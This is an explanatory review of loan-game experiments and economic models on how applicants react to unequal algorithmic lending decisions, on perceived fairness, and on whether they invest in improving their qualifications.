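In the repeated loan game, unequal treatment did not detectably lower fairness ratings on average. Gemalmaz and Yin had participants rate six statements about the lender's fairness from 1 to 5, then added up the answers. In Study 1, disadvantaged applicants' totals were 0.68 points lower than those of applicants treated equally (p = 0.039), a difference of only about a tenth of a point per statement. Advantaged applicants' totals were 0.57 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

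Gemalmaz and Yin offer two explanations for the contrast with the one-shot study. The colours have no history of discrimination, so participants may have been less sensitive to the inequality. Or applying repeatedly may shift people's attention to their own earnings, because advantaged people can profit by staying and disadvantaged people can quit. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of inequality they displayed, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

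Fairness ratings differed by credit score, which the averages don't show. People with high scores rated the unequal lender as less fair than the equal one, but there was no sign that they left it sooner. People with low scores rated it as slightly fairer, mainly because of those in the advantaged group. The people most pleased with the bias seem to have been those who gained from it despite a low score.

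Participants also answered survey questions about how much they cared about fairness, for instance whether they would stop using an unfair system even if it favoured them. Those who said they cared more gave lower fairness ratings and quit earlier with both lenders, but Gemalmaz and Yin found no sign that they reacted more strongly to the unequal one.

Surprisingly, participants in Study 2 rated the lender as fairer when it favoured the other group than when it treated both groups equally (p = 0.011). They also seemed to rate it as fairer when it favoured their own group, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.066). In their comments, some participants in the version that favoured the other group praised the lender for approving most people with high scores and still giving people with low scores a chance. They had apparently noticed its high overall approval rate, which was 57.5% in that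 version, compared with 50% under equal treatment and 42.5% when it favoured the participants' own group. Study 1 could not have revealed a response to the overall approval rate, because both of its lenders approved 50% of applicants.

Gemalmaz and Yin conclude that a person judges a lender's fairness by how often she can expect approval ("me"), whether she does better or worse than the other group ("me vs. others"), and how often the lender approves people in general ("us").

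The pooled data support the last two parts better than the first. Being better off than the other group raised the fairness total by 0.92 points, while being worse off lowered it by 0.30, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. An increase of 7.5 percentage points in overall approvals raised the total by about 0.79. Higher overall approvals could therefore outweigh the disadvantage of being worse off, which would explain the surprising result. A person's own approval rate had only a weak effect on the fairness total, although it best predicted whether she stayed.

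This explanation is tentative because Gemalmaz and Yin looked for an effect of generosity after reading the comments. They also can't tell from their data whether people care about approvals overall, approvals of high-scoring applicants or approvals of low-scoring applicants, because all three rose and fell together.

### Expecting approval and having been approved

The approval rate in these regressions is the one the flowcharts displayed for people like the participant. It does not include the lender's decisions on her own applications. Two people with the same approval rate have the same expected reward from applying again, even if their experienced reward, the results of their earlier applications, differs. A real person may take these past results into account, although the benchmark applicant ignores them.

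The regressions cannot separate the effect of better odds on staying from the effect of past approvals, because people with better odds are also approved more often. Suppose that participants never look at the flowcharts, always stay after an approval, and leave after 12% of refusals. They would apply 8.5 times on average with a 70% approval rate and 7.0 times with a 30% rate, which is about the gap that the experiments found.

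Now suppose that participants look only at the flowcharts and ignore their own results. In each round, 3.6% of those with a 70% chance of approval leave, as do 8.4% of those with a 30% chance. This population would produce the same averages as the first. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare people with the same odds but different results. In the first population, only applicants the lender had just refused would leave, while in the second, refused and approved applicants would leave equally often.

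The game allows a clean comparison of quitting between approved and refused applicants. Everyone had to apply in the first round, and the lender approved applicants at random at a given rate, so among people who faced the same rate, those approved and those refused differed only in luck. With 1,445 participants across the two studies, a difference between 12% quitting and none would be easy to see. The published regressions don't include this comparison, which would be directly relevant to the theoretical models in which applicants react to the last decision.

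Research on other repeated choices gives reasons to expect that experience has an effect, but findings differ on its direction. Participants in the loan game were shown the odds and also saw their own results. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) examined choices of this kind in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, and research on such choices suggests that people often discount the stated odds once they have their own results.

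"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple strategy of repeating a choice after a reward and changing it after a loss. In *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour*, Westerman, Hallam and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people often fall back on it in games without a clear best strategy, such as rock, paper, scissors. But they also describe an experiment by Forder and Dyson in which players tended to repeat a choice after a win but did not reliably change it after a loss. Switching between moves in a game is also very different from giving up on a lender.

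Investors may even do the reverse. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) used brokerage records and experiments to show that people planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but in practice stopped early after gains and kept taking risks after losses. An applicant who did the same would be more likely to reapply after a refusal than after an approval.

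A lottery for shares in India is a closer parallel to the loan game, because researchers measured whether people applied again. India's stock market regulator required companies to allot shares to small investors at random when far too many people applied for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Learning from noise* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2019) compared winners with losers over the next six months. Winners became more likely to apply for other IPOs if their shares rose in value, and less likely if the shares fell.

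Receiving shares therefore brought people back only if the shares made money, whereas every approval in the loan game paid 100 coins. The extra cash is unlikely to explain why investors returned, since the average gain was $62 and they had to deposit $1,750 to take part. Anagol and colleagues conclude that investors mistook their luck for skill. Among those with four or more past IPO experiences, a win no longer increased applications. If loan applicants behaved similarly, an early approval might keep them applying for a while but matter less after several rounds. However, investors who keep applying may already differ from others, so the effect may not have disappeared because of experience.

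Applicants for research grants, who put much more work into each application, are also less likely to apply again if they are rejected. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who scored just above the funding threshold for an early-career grant with those who scored just below it, two groups that differed little in ability. Of those just above the threshold, 59% later applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40% of those just below it.

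But winning the first grant may also have improved a researcher's real chances of winning the next. About 26% of all narrow winners and 10% of all narrow losers later received a mid-career grant, or about 44% and 25% of those who applied for one. Some losers may not have applied again because they correctly expected worse odds, and others because the rejection had discouraged them more than it should have. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who narrowly missed don't assume that applying again is hopeless. The bakery owner's refusal notice includes the reasons for the decision but not how close she came to approval.

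## What changes when applicants can pay to improve

In the 2022 game, an applicant with poor odds could only keep applying or quit. The 2024 game also let applicants pay 5 coins to try to move up one credit level before applying. Gemalmaz and Yin ran three experiments with this game, with 1,497 participants in total. Unequal treatment had no reliable effect in any of them on how often people tried to improve or how long they kept applying. But in most versions, disadvantaged participants rated the lender as less fair than participants under equal treatment did.

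### The three experiments

In Study 1, every improvement attempt by the 368 participants had a 44% chance of success, whatever their credit level. In Study 2, with 713 participants, the chance was lowest for people with low scores in one version and highest for them in the other. Either pattern is plausible for a real business. An owner with messy accounts may find the first steps easy and later ones hard, while an owner with heavy debts may find the first steps hardest because interest takes the money she needs to pay down the debts.

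In Study 3, Gemalmaz and Yin grouped the 416 participants by their own gender instead of using colours as groups, so the unequal lender favoured one gender over the other. They equalised the bonuses so that the lender's bias didn't affect real pay. They didn't tell participants this, so people had reason to play as if the bias would affect their pay.

Gemalmaz and Yin used regressions to estimate how much each outcome differed between people under unequal and equal treatment, and how it changed with the starting credit level. They showed the uncertainty with bootstrap intervals. Bootstrapping means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the participants, so that some people appear several times and others not at all, and redoing the estimate each time. The interval is the range that contains most of these estimates, usually 95%. The method suits retention, which must fall between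 one and ten rounds and so does not follow a bell curve. An effect counts as reliable here if its interval excludes zero.

### How often people applied and tried to improve

In Study 1, people applied 6.23 times on average to the equal lender and 6.58 times to the unequal one, counting the compulsory first round. They tried to improve an average of 4.11 times with each lender, which was 79% of the optional rounds with the equal lender and 74% with the unequal one.

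This is close to the best they could have done, given how long they stayed. An applicant who knows that she will apply 5.23 more times should try to improve every time except the last, or about 4.2 times. There may be mistakes that don't show up in the averages, because some people may have tried every time and others hardly at all. But there is no sign that people in general neglected a cheap and useful investment.

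The benchmark also predicts equal effort among applicants who stay, since each step up was worth the same to both groups. Bias would be more discouraging if the lender gave disadvantaged applicants only 3 points for a step that earned others 7, because they would then have a good financial reason to try less. The 2024 experiments did not include such a lender, so they cannot show how people respond when bias reduces the reward for improving.

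They also do little to show whether people weigh costs and benefits or react to the last decision, the two rules in theorists' earlier models. Suppose people try to improve after 90% of refusals but only 60% of approvals. The lender refuses disadvantaged applicants 20 percentage points more often, so they would try to improve in an additional 6% of rounds, or about a third of an attempt over the whole game. With roughly 92 people in each group, Study 1 was far too small to detect that difference. A better test would compare what the same people did after approvals and after refusals.

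People who started with higher scores made fewer improvement attempts in all three studies, partly because they had less room to rise. Someone who starts at 700–750 reaches the top after two successes, so if she stays to the end and tries whenever it is worthwhile, she makes 4.4 attempts on average, compared with 7.8 for someone who starts at 550–600. But under the benchmark, people who start below 500 with the equal lender should leave after one application without trying to improve, so attempts should rise with the starting score over the full range. Participants' attempts fell instead, mainly because so many people with low scores stayed.

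### Participants and the payoff-maximising benchmark

The table compares the participants in Study 1 with the benchmark applicant.

| | Benchmark | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, equal lender | 5.9 | 6.23 |
| Applications, unequal lender | 6.1 | 6.58 |
| Applications, advantaged group | 7.5 | 6.91 |
| Applications, disadvantaged group | 4.7 | 6.26 |
| Improvement attempts, equal lender | 3.7 | 4.11 |
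| Improvement attempts, unequal lender | 3.8 | 4.11 |
| Extra applications per starting level | about 1.5 with the equal lender | about 0.22 |

Participants did not calculate well, even though their averages for the two lenders are very close to the benchmark. If retention rose in a straight line with the starting level, people who started below 500 with the equal lender applied about 5.7 times on average, when they should have applied once. Those who started at 500 or above applied about 6.7 times, when they should have applied 9.9 times. In the average, the first group's extra applications almost cancel out the second group's missing ones.

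The gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups was 0.65 rounds, while the benchmark predicts about 2.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this shortfall. Based on how much retention varied from person to person, the margin of error is roughly 1.1 rounds either way. The true gap could therefore be zero or as much as 1.7 rounds, but 2.8 is well outside that range. The benchmark also predicts that disadvantaged people would apply 1.2 fewer times than people with the equal lender, but the bootstrap interval for that difference runs from 0.88 fewer to 1.01 more.

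Some people may have stayed too long because they were too optimistic about the unknown success rate. To break even, someone who starts at 450–500 with the equal lender and plays to the end needs 54% of her attempts to succeed, not far above the true rate of 44%. At 400–450 she would need 74%, and at 350–400 she would need 94%, which a few failures should have ruled out. At 300–350, even if all nine attempts succeeded, she would finish 45 coins below where she stood after the first round. People who stayed at the bottom of the scale must have misjudged more than the success rate or wanted something other than coins.

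The stakes may have been too low for people who started below 500 to care. Their extra applications cost them about 40 cents on average if they tried to improve each time, nearly a tenth of the median participant's earnings. Perhaps they accepted the loss because they found the game more interesting than the next task on Mechanical Turk. In their 2022 paper, Gemalmaz and Yin had already questioned whether their results would hold if participants had more "skin in the game" or if approval paid much more compared with the fee.

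People on such platforms often respond weakly to pay. Gagnon, Bosmans and Riedl (2025), in *Unfair Chances and Labor Supply*, paid British workers on Prolific, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk, to type lines of random characters for as long as they liked, up to 65 minutes. Workers typed 43.2 lines on average at 3 pence a line and 44.0 at 6 pence, which was not a significant difference. If money barely affects when online workers stop, a weak response to the odds in the loan game may reflect the paid online setting more than the behaviour of people who need a loan.

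A bakery owner has far more at stake than 40 cents, and it isn't obvious how that would change her choices. She might work out her chances more carefully and stop applying sooner when they are poor. Or she might keep applying despite poor odds because one approval could save her business, whereas an approval in the game was worth only 20 cents more than the fee.

### Who called the lender unfair

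Disadvantaged people may have noticed the bias even though it had no reliable effect on their behaviour. The table compares their fairness ratings with those of people under equal treatment.

| Experiment | Difference in perceived fairness, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|
| Study 1, improvement equally hard at all levels | 1.41 points lower |
| Study 2, improvement hardest for people with low scores | 2.14 points lower |
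| Study 2, improvement easiest for people with low scores | no reliable difference |
| Study 3, groups based on the participant's own gender | 1.38 points lower |

On the six-statement total that Gemalmaz and Yin used in 2022, a drop of 1.41 would be about a quarter of a point per statement. That is modest, but about twice the 0.68-point drop they found for disadvantaged people in that game. The drop for gender was about as large as the drop for colours in Study 1, which is surprising because they had suspected that people would be more sensitive to unequal treatment when the groups had a real history of discrimination.

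Gemalmaz and Yin explain the contrast within Study 2 by two comparisons an applicant can make. She can compare herself with others, using the flowcharts, which show that the lender approves the favoured group more often at the same credit level. She can also compare herself with her own past, and a rising score shows her that she is making progress. If the early steps are easy, an applicant with a low score soon sees her own progress. If they are hard, her score stays low and the favoured group's higher approval rate is more noticeable.

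A disadvantaged applicant has to rise three levels to pass an advantaged applicant's starting approval rate. If, hypothetically, 60% of attempts to improve succeed, this takes five attempts on average. If 20% succeed, it takes 15 on average, which is more than the game allows, so most disadvantaged applicants would never pass that rate.

The explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone support it only weakly. The drop was reliable in one version and not in the other, but the two estimates could still be close together, on either side of the threshold for significance. Showing that the drops differ requires a test of the difference between them. The game also allows a more direct check, because luck decides who succeeds among people who make their first attempt at the same credit level. If people judge a lender partly by their own progress, those who succeeded on that attempt should later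 rate it as fairer than those who failed.

More frequent refusals could explain only a small part of the lower ratings that disadvantaged people gave in the loan game, if people reacted as they had in 2022. Gemalmaz and Yin estimated then that a person's fairness total rose by 0.81 points for every 100 percentage points of approval rate. An approval rate 10 percentage points lower would therefore reduce the total by 0.08 points, but the observed drop was 1.41. In the one-shot study by Wang and colleagues, failing did lower the rating more than seeing unequal error rates did. Most of the drop in the loan game must still come from something other than refusals, and comparison with the favoured group is the obvious candidate.

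### Whether the chance to improve made the difference

In the 2022 study, disadvantaged people applied 0.69 fewer times than people under equal treatment. In the 2024 study, where applicants could also pay to improve, Gemalmaz and Yin found no reliable drop. They suggest that the chance to improve shifts people's attention from the lender's fairness to their own earnings, so disadvantaged applicants focus on raising their scores and give the bias less weight when deciding whether to keep applying.

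One difficulty is that unfairness had not detectably driven people away in 2022 either. Gemalmaz and Yin found that people responded to their own odds of approval and not to the other group's, so there was no detectable protest that the chance to improve could have prevented.

The fairness ratings also fit poorly with the idea that people stopped thinking about fairness. If they had, the bias should have lowered their ratings less than before, but it lowered them more. The explanation could still hold if people's attention shifts away from fairness while they play and returns when they are asked about it in a survey. Only an experiment that measured attention during the game could confirm this.

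There is also no sign that applicants responded more strongly to their odds, as they should if they were concentrating on earnings. Retention rose by about 0.22 rounds per credit level in Study 1, or 3.1 rounds for every 100 percentage points of approval rate, compared with 3.74 in 2022. In both games, retention rose about one-sixth as steeply with the credit score as it would have for a payoff-maximising applicant. In Study 3, people with higher starting scores did not reliably stay longer.

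The two sets of results are consistent with people responding to their odds in the same way, with no separate effect from the chance to improve. At 3.74 rounds per 100 points, a credit level worth 7 points should add 0.26 rounds, and in Study 1 it added 0.22. The 20-point difference between the groups should produce a gap of 0.75 rounds, and in Study 1 it was 0.65.

So the reliable effect disappeared because the unequal lender was less unequal in 2024 and the sample was smaller. The lender lowered the approval rate of disadvantaged people by 10 points, compared with 15 on average in 2022, so one would expect them to apply only 0.37 fewer times. Study 1 had fewer than half as many participants as the 2022 experiment. With a sample of that size, researchers would detect such a drop only about one time in eight, and they would need more than 4,000 people to have a good chance.

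The 2022 estimate showed a drop and the 2024 estimate did not, but comparing them directly also gives no good evidence that something changed. The interval for disadvantaged people in Study 1, from 0.88 fewer applications to 1.01 more, includes the earlier drop of 0.69. The two estimates differ by about three-quarters of an application, with a standard error of nearly 0.6, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

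Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the chance to improve, because every participant in 2024 had that chance. Comparing them with people from 2022 means comparing two games that also differed in other ways:

- The 2022 lender distinguished only between scores above and below 660, while the 2024 lender had 11 levels.
- A coin was worth a third more in 2024.
- The 2024 flowcharts covered about ten times as many simulated applicants and included people close to the participant's own credit level.

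An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving half the participants the 5-coin option and having the other half play the same game without it. If the option keeps people from quitting, unequal treatment should drive away more disadvantaged people in the group without it.

### Evidence from unequal pay

Study 3 found no reliable effect of gender bias on effort or retention, but experiments on pay have found one. Gagnon, Bosmans and Riedl (2025), in *The Effect of Gender Discrimination on Labor Supply*, used the same kind of typing task and let workers decide when to stop. Lower-paid workers learned that a partner earned twice as much for the same work, and in one condition they also learned that the reason was gender. They did less work when they knew the reason was gender, even though their own wage per line was the same.

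*We work less when we're paid less because of our gender*, a research summary from Aarhus University, reports on about 4,000 workers. Those whom the pay scheme disadvantaged by gender did 10% less work than workers who faced the same pay gap with no reason given, and 14% less than workers with equal pay. Women reacted more strongly, doing 20% less than under equal pay. Stopping early reduced only the workers' own earnings and could not hurt an employer. Gagnon and colleagues found that lower morale caused the drop in work.

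The loan game may have had too few participants to detect a reaction of this size. The working-paper version of *The Effect of Gender Discrimination on Labor Supply* reports the drops as 0.16 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). In the loan game, that would be roughly 0.6 to 0.8 rounds. With 416 participants, about a quarter of them disadvantaged, Study 3 had only about a 40% chance of detecting the larger drop, so its result is compatible with an effect as large as the one on typing.

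There is also reason to expect a smaller effect in the loan game, where an improvement attempt cost 2 cents and took no real work. Typing ever-longer lines of random characters is tedious, and a worker with low morale will find it harder to continue. For a bakery owner, improvement might mean a year of careful bookkeeping and smaller pay cheques for herself, which is much closer to the typing task. If discrimination works by making effort feel harder, its effect might not appear in a game where people buy improvement, even with thousands of participants.

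Another difference is that the lender's bias gave the groups unequal chances, whereas the workers faced unequal pay. Gagnon and colleagues separated the two in their experiment on unfair chances, in which a lottery decided which of two workers earned 6 pence a line and which earned 3. In some pairs both workers had a 50% chance of the higher wage, while in others one had a 75% chance and the other 25%. Theory and earlier research on how people redistribute money suggested that workers who lost an unfair lottery would do less work than those who lost a fair one.

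Low-paid workers typed an average of 37.4 lines after a fair lottery and 39.2 after an unfair one, a difference that was not significant. Both groups typed less than workers whose partners earned the same low wage, who averaged 43.2 lines. The 13% drop from equal pay to the fair lottery was significant on its own, but only marginally so after a correction for the number of tests. People's work seems to have depended on how their pay compared with someone else's, and not on whether the process was fair.

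This is the best outside support for the idea that people can consider a lender unfair and still behave much as they otherwise would. But the workers knew their wage before they began, so the odds no longer affected them. A loan applicant faces both the unfair process and the same bad odds each time she applies. To find out which one she responds to, a study would have to separate them, as the 2022 experiment did.

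People may also take unequal treatment more calmly from an algorithm than from a person. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 382 workers did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mix of the two. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not decline. The researchers think this is because people react less emotionally when an AI system judges them.

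That could help explain why people in the loan game stayed, but not why disadvantaged participants rated the lender as less fair. Every participant applied to an algorithm, so Gemalmaz and Yin could not check whether a human loan officer with the same approval rates would have led more people to leave. The game also had no rival bank, so it shows only how long people put up with a lender when leaving means giving up on credit.

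### Guidance as a way to keep applicants

Gemalmaz and Yin advise organisations that want to keep their users to offer guidance on how to improve. If people keep applying because they can work towards a better result, showing them how should help to retain them. Gemalmaz and Yin also warn that a lender could use this advice to keep people engaged with a system that treats them unfairly.

The experiments do not test the advice, because all participants had the option to improve and Gemalmaz and Yin did not vary how much guidance participants received. Guidance might increase retention by showing people how to improve, but it might also lead some to quit by showing them how much they still have to improve.

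The warning has more support, because many participants already stayed longer than was good for them. Suppose the lender encourages everyone who starts at 400–450 to keep trying, and they all play to the end and try to improve in every round but the last. Over the nine optional rounds, an advantaged applicant loses about 1 cent on average, an applicant with the equal lender 37 cents and a disadvantaged applicant 73 cents. A lender that counted only how many people kept applying would consider the encouragement a success in all three cases.

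Retention is therefore a poor measure of whether guidance helps applicants. A better one is how many approvals they get for what they spend on fees and improvement. To do well on it, a lender would have to tell applicants how likely an attempt to improve is to succeed and how much it would raise their chance of approval. The bakery owner can learn neither from her refusal notice. The lender would also sometimes have to tell applicants to wait before applying again. Unlike a participant in the game, a real owner can improve without applying, so the most useful guidance for her may be to improve before she applies again.

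## When investing in a better qualification pays

Whether the bakery owner should improve her business before applying again depends mainly on how much the improvement would raise her chance of approval. She has little reason to spend money on her credit standing if that could only raise her chance from 70% to 71%, but she may have a very good reason if it could raise her chance from 20% to 60%.

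Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, worked out the general rule for jobs. Their workers decide whether to acquire a skill before an employer tests them and chooses who gets the better position. In terms of loans, a person invests if

$$R\,(p_q-p_u)\ \ge\ c$$

Here $R$ is the value of approval to the applicant, $p_q$ is her chance of approval if she is qualified, $p_u$ is her chance if she is not, and $c$ is the cost of becoming qualified. The difference $p_q-p_u$ is the slope of the lender's rule. If an attempt to qualify can fail, its value is multiplied by its success rate.

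### Equal approval rates, different slopes

In an invented example, approval is worth $3,000 to every owner, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly across owners from $0 to $3,000. Half of all bakeries and half of all garages are qualified at the start. The lender approves half of each, but it is better at telling qualified from unqualified bakeries than it is with garages.

| | Bakeries | Garages |
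|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if qualified | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate if unqualified | 20% | 40% |
| Average approval rate at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Value of becoming qualified | $1,800 | $600 |
| Share of owners who then invest | 60% | 20% |
| Average approval rate afterwards | 56% | 44% |

If a better qualification costs $1,000, it is worth buying for a bakery owner but not for a garage owner. The two groups' approval rates are equal at the start, so comparing them then would reveal no bias. Once the owners have responded, the bakeries' approval rate is 12 percentage points higher, although the lender hasn't changed its rule. Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game had the opposite design, with unequal approval rates but equal gains in approval from a better qualification.

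Coate and Loury show that an owner's incentive to invest in a better qualification disappears as the lender comes close to approving everyone or no one, because she gets the loan without improving in the first case and doesn't get it even if she improves in the second.

Groups that start out identical can also end up with different slopes. Suppose the lender's check of a business returns pass, fail or unclear, as in one of Coate and Loury's examples. Using invented numbers, suppose a qualified owner passes 30% of the time, an unqualified owner fails 60% of the time, and all their other results are unclear. Approval is again worth $3,000, and costs vary as before.

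If the lender approves unclear files, all qualified owners and 40% of unqualified owners get a loan. Becoming qualified therefore raises an owner's chance of a loan by 60 percentage points, and 60% of owners invest. If the lender refuses unclear files, 30% of qualified owners and no unqualified owners get a loan. Becoming qualified then raises the chance by only 30 points, so 30% of owners invest.

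A policy of approving unclear files and a policy of refusing them can each produce the qualification rate that justifies it. In a group where 60% of applicants are qualified, 72% of the unclear files come from qualified applicants, so a lender that wants better than even odds should approve them. In a group where 30% are qualified, the figure is 43%, so the lender should refuse them. The lender would be right about both groups, but its own expectations would be the only cause of the difference between them.

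A single lender may not be able to end this, because owners often have to invest before they know where they will apply. Requiring equal approval rates doesn't always help either. Coate and Loury point out that an employer who still thinks badly of a group may comply by lowering the standard for that group so far that people in it can succeed without the skill.

### People who weigh cost against benefit

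*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) applies the investment rule over many rounds. In each round, a new set of people decide whether to invest, and the institution then picks the decision rule that earns it the most. People judge their prospects by how the institution treats qualified and unqualified members of their own group. Gemalmaz and Yin discuss this cost-benefit model.

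If a rule could identify qualified people perfectly, groups with the same costs would all settle at the same high rate of investment. But the same score can mean different things in different groups. Suppose the bakeries that can repay are those scoring above 50 out of 100, the garages that can repay are those scoring above 70, and the lender has to use one cut-off for both. The table gives an example calculated from Liu and colleagues' formulas, with approval worth half the highest investment cost.

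| Cut-off | Bakeries that invest | Garages that invest | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 58 | 42% | 42% | No |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

The equal outcome is unstable. If slightly more bakeries than usual invest one year, the lender earns more by moving its cut-off to 50, which discourages garages and makes the bakeries' lead permanent. Which group ends up ahead depends on where the two started. (The calculation assumes that the lender's possible gains on bakeries balance its possible losses on garages.)

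Liu and colleagues find that making investment cheaper for a disadvantaged group creates a better equilibrium for that group, though it may not always reach it. In their simulations with US credit scores, large subsidies for one group also lowered investment by other groups. They acknowledge as a weakness that people in their model can simply decide to become qualified. In lending, a good business operator can still default after an economic shock.

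### People changed by the last decision

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) assigns each applicant a probability of being qualified next time, rather than modeling her reasoning. The probability depends on whether she is qualified now and whether the lender has just approved her. It covers her willingness to make an effort, how much of a burden that effort is, and the support she gets from others.

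Approval could raise or lower this probability. With the loan, the bakery owner can buy ovens that use less gas, earn more and build a record of repayments. But she might relax once she has the money, while a refused owner works to reduce her debts. Zhang and colleagues call the first effect "leg-up" and the second "lack of motivation".

The balance between the two effects determines whether a lender's generosity improves its applicants. In the invented example below, a cautious lender approves 70% of qualified and 30% of unqualified owners, and a generous one approves 90% and 50%.

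| | Approval helps | Approval saps effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unqualified owner is qualified next time, if refused | 20% | 40% |
| The same, if approved | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that a qualified owner is still qualified next time, if refused | 70% | 90% |
| The same, if approved | 90% | 70% |
| Long-run share qualified, cautious lender | 62% | 59% |
| Long-run share qualified, generous lender | 71% | 52% |

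Zhang and colleagues consider two groups whose scores mean the same thing but who respond differently to lending decisions. If approval helps applicants become or stay qualified, a fairness rule that makes the lender approve both groups at the same rate narrows the gap in qualification, or at least doesn't widen it. If approval reduces applicants' effort, the rule tends to widen the gap.

Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership for borrowers improved repayment. But they chose the probabilities in their own credit simulation, so it cannot show which effect is stronger. The loan game could provide part of the answer, because an approval gave people coins but did not make their next improvement attempt more likely to succeed. If people tried less after approvals, the reason would have to be motivation.

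### Effort that lasts, arrives late or wears off

In the model by Harris and colleagues, the effects of honest effort carry over to later rounds. The applicant has a fixed amount of effort for each round and wants the highest total score across all rounds. Suppose a round of honest effort adds 2 points to her score in that round and in every later one, while a round of gaming adds 5 points once. She games if there is only one round, but with ten she works honestly for the first eight and games in the last two, because honest effort would then add at most 4 points.

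More rounds therefore make it easier to induce honest effort, but if applicants know when the rounds will end, their incentive weakens as the end approaches. Harris and colleagues also assume that the evaluator announces its rules for all rounds at the start. A real lender would find that hard to promise, as the SBA's changes to its score requirement suggest.

Improvement may also take time to show. A business that starts paying its bills on time will not have a better credit score the next morning. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, model an applicant who makes one effort at the start and then moves gradually towards the profile the lender wants. They measure her fit with that profile on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender approves her once her fit reaches its threshold. Her payoff is

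$$U=\frac{1}{(1+r)^{H}}-k$$

where $k$ is her effort, between 0 and 1, $H$ is the time until approval, and $r$ is her impatience. More effort shortens the wait but costs more. A worse starting position lengthens the wait, because people with a poor fit also improve more slowly.

With a threshold of 0.8 and an impatience of 0.5, an approval one period away is worth two-thirds of an immediate one. By Xie and colleagues' formulas, an applicant whose qualification starts at 0.6 should then make an effort of about 0.32 and wait roughly two periods. An applicant who starts at 0.5 should do nothing, because no amount of effort would be worthwhile. The dividing line is 0.52, but it falls to 0.05 at an impatience of 0.1, so almost everyone tries.

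At the line where investing starts to pay, the best level of effort jumps from zero to about a third of the maximum, because a smaller effort would mean too long a wait. Offering slightly better terms could therefore have a large effect on people near the line but no effect on most people.

A lender that wanted as much improvement as possible would have to avoid setting its threshold too high, because few people would try, or too low, because those who tried would have little left to gain. Xie and colleagues show that the best threshold falls as people become more impatient.

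In another version of the model, applicants forget part of what they learned. An applicant who makes only a partial effort then settles between her starting point and the lender's ideal. The optimal effort in this version is always below 0.35, so she may never qualify for a demanding loan, however long she waits.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, combine decay with a series of increasingly hard tests, each with a higher reward. For example, a lender might offer a small credit line, then an equipment loan, then a mortgage on the premises. After each test, the applicant moves up a level, moves down, or stays where she is because the classifier's confidence is too low for a decision. If the classifier estimates a 50% chance that she is qualified, she always stays. At 90%, she has a 58% chance of moving up, a 6% chance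 of moving down and a 36% chance of staying.

A unit of real improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming, so an applicant who considers only the present round will choose gaming. But some of her real quality would carry over to later rounds. Suppose the lender requires 10 units of quality and she keeps 90% of her real quality from one round to the next. Once she has reached 10, she needs only one new unit per round to stay there, while someone with no real quality has to fake all 10 every time. Maintaining real quality therefore takes less effort than gaming as long as a unit of improvement takes less than ten times the effort of a unit of gaming. If she kept only half of her quality, she would need five new units per round, and the limit would fall from ten times to twice the effort.

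Huang and colleagues find that the lender can make honest improvement a better long-run strategy than gaming by raising the difficulty of each level in small steps, so that the next level is always worth working for. If the steps are badly chosen, applicants with no real qualification can reach very high levels by gaming.

### How to test the models

The loan game could test each of these ideas, in most cases with a change to its rules.

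| Model | Comparison or change to the loan game | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Give two groups the same average approval rate but different gains per credit level | People who gain less per level try less often, whatever the last decision was |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compare people at the same level after approvals and after refusals | People try more often after one of the two |
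| Harris and colleagues | Tell some people they have three rounds and others ten | People with more rounds try in a larger share of them |
| Xie and colleagues | Use a fixed cut-off and make each gain arrive several rounds late | People far below the cut-off don't try |
| Huang and colleagues | Let credit levels fall without upkeep, and vary the distance between levels | People keep investing when the next level is close |

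Liu and colleagues note that collecting the real data they need would require randomised trials. The existing loan experiments provide only hints. Participants with low scores made more attempts to improve than high scorers did, which doesn't look like the giving up that Xie and colleagues predict. But successful improvements in the game took effect immediately, so those participants never had to wait for the benefit.

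### Hiring games over many rounds

Economists have run experiments in which people repeatedly chose whether to pay for a qualification. Most of these experiments are about hiring and test whether a group can stay behind only because employers expect it to.

In *Discrimination* (2005), Anderson, Fryer and Holt describe one such game by Fryer, Goeree and Holt. Half the workers were purple and half were green. In each round, a worker learned the cost of investing and decided whether to invest. An employer then saw the worker's colour and test result and decided whether to hire the worker. Workers who had invested were more likely to get a good test result.

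For the first ten rounds, investing cost green workers between nothing and 50 cents, and purple workers between 50 cents and $1. After that, it cost everyone between nothing and $1. The researchers didn't tell the players about the difference. In every session, green workers invested more and got hired more often than purple workers during the first ten rounds.

The results after that varied. In one session, the green workers kept their lead. Purple workers began to invest more as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten rounds to respond because they couldn't see the investments of workers they didn't hire. Even then, purple workers invested less and were hired less often than green workers. Four of the six employers used colour in their decisions. Two of them, for example, hired green workers with bad test results but not purple ones.

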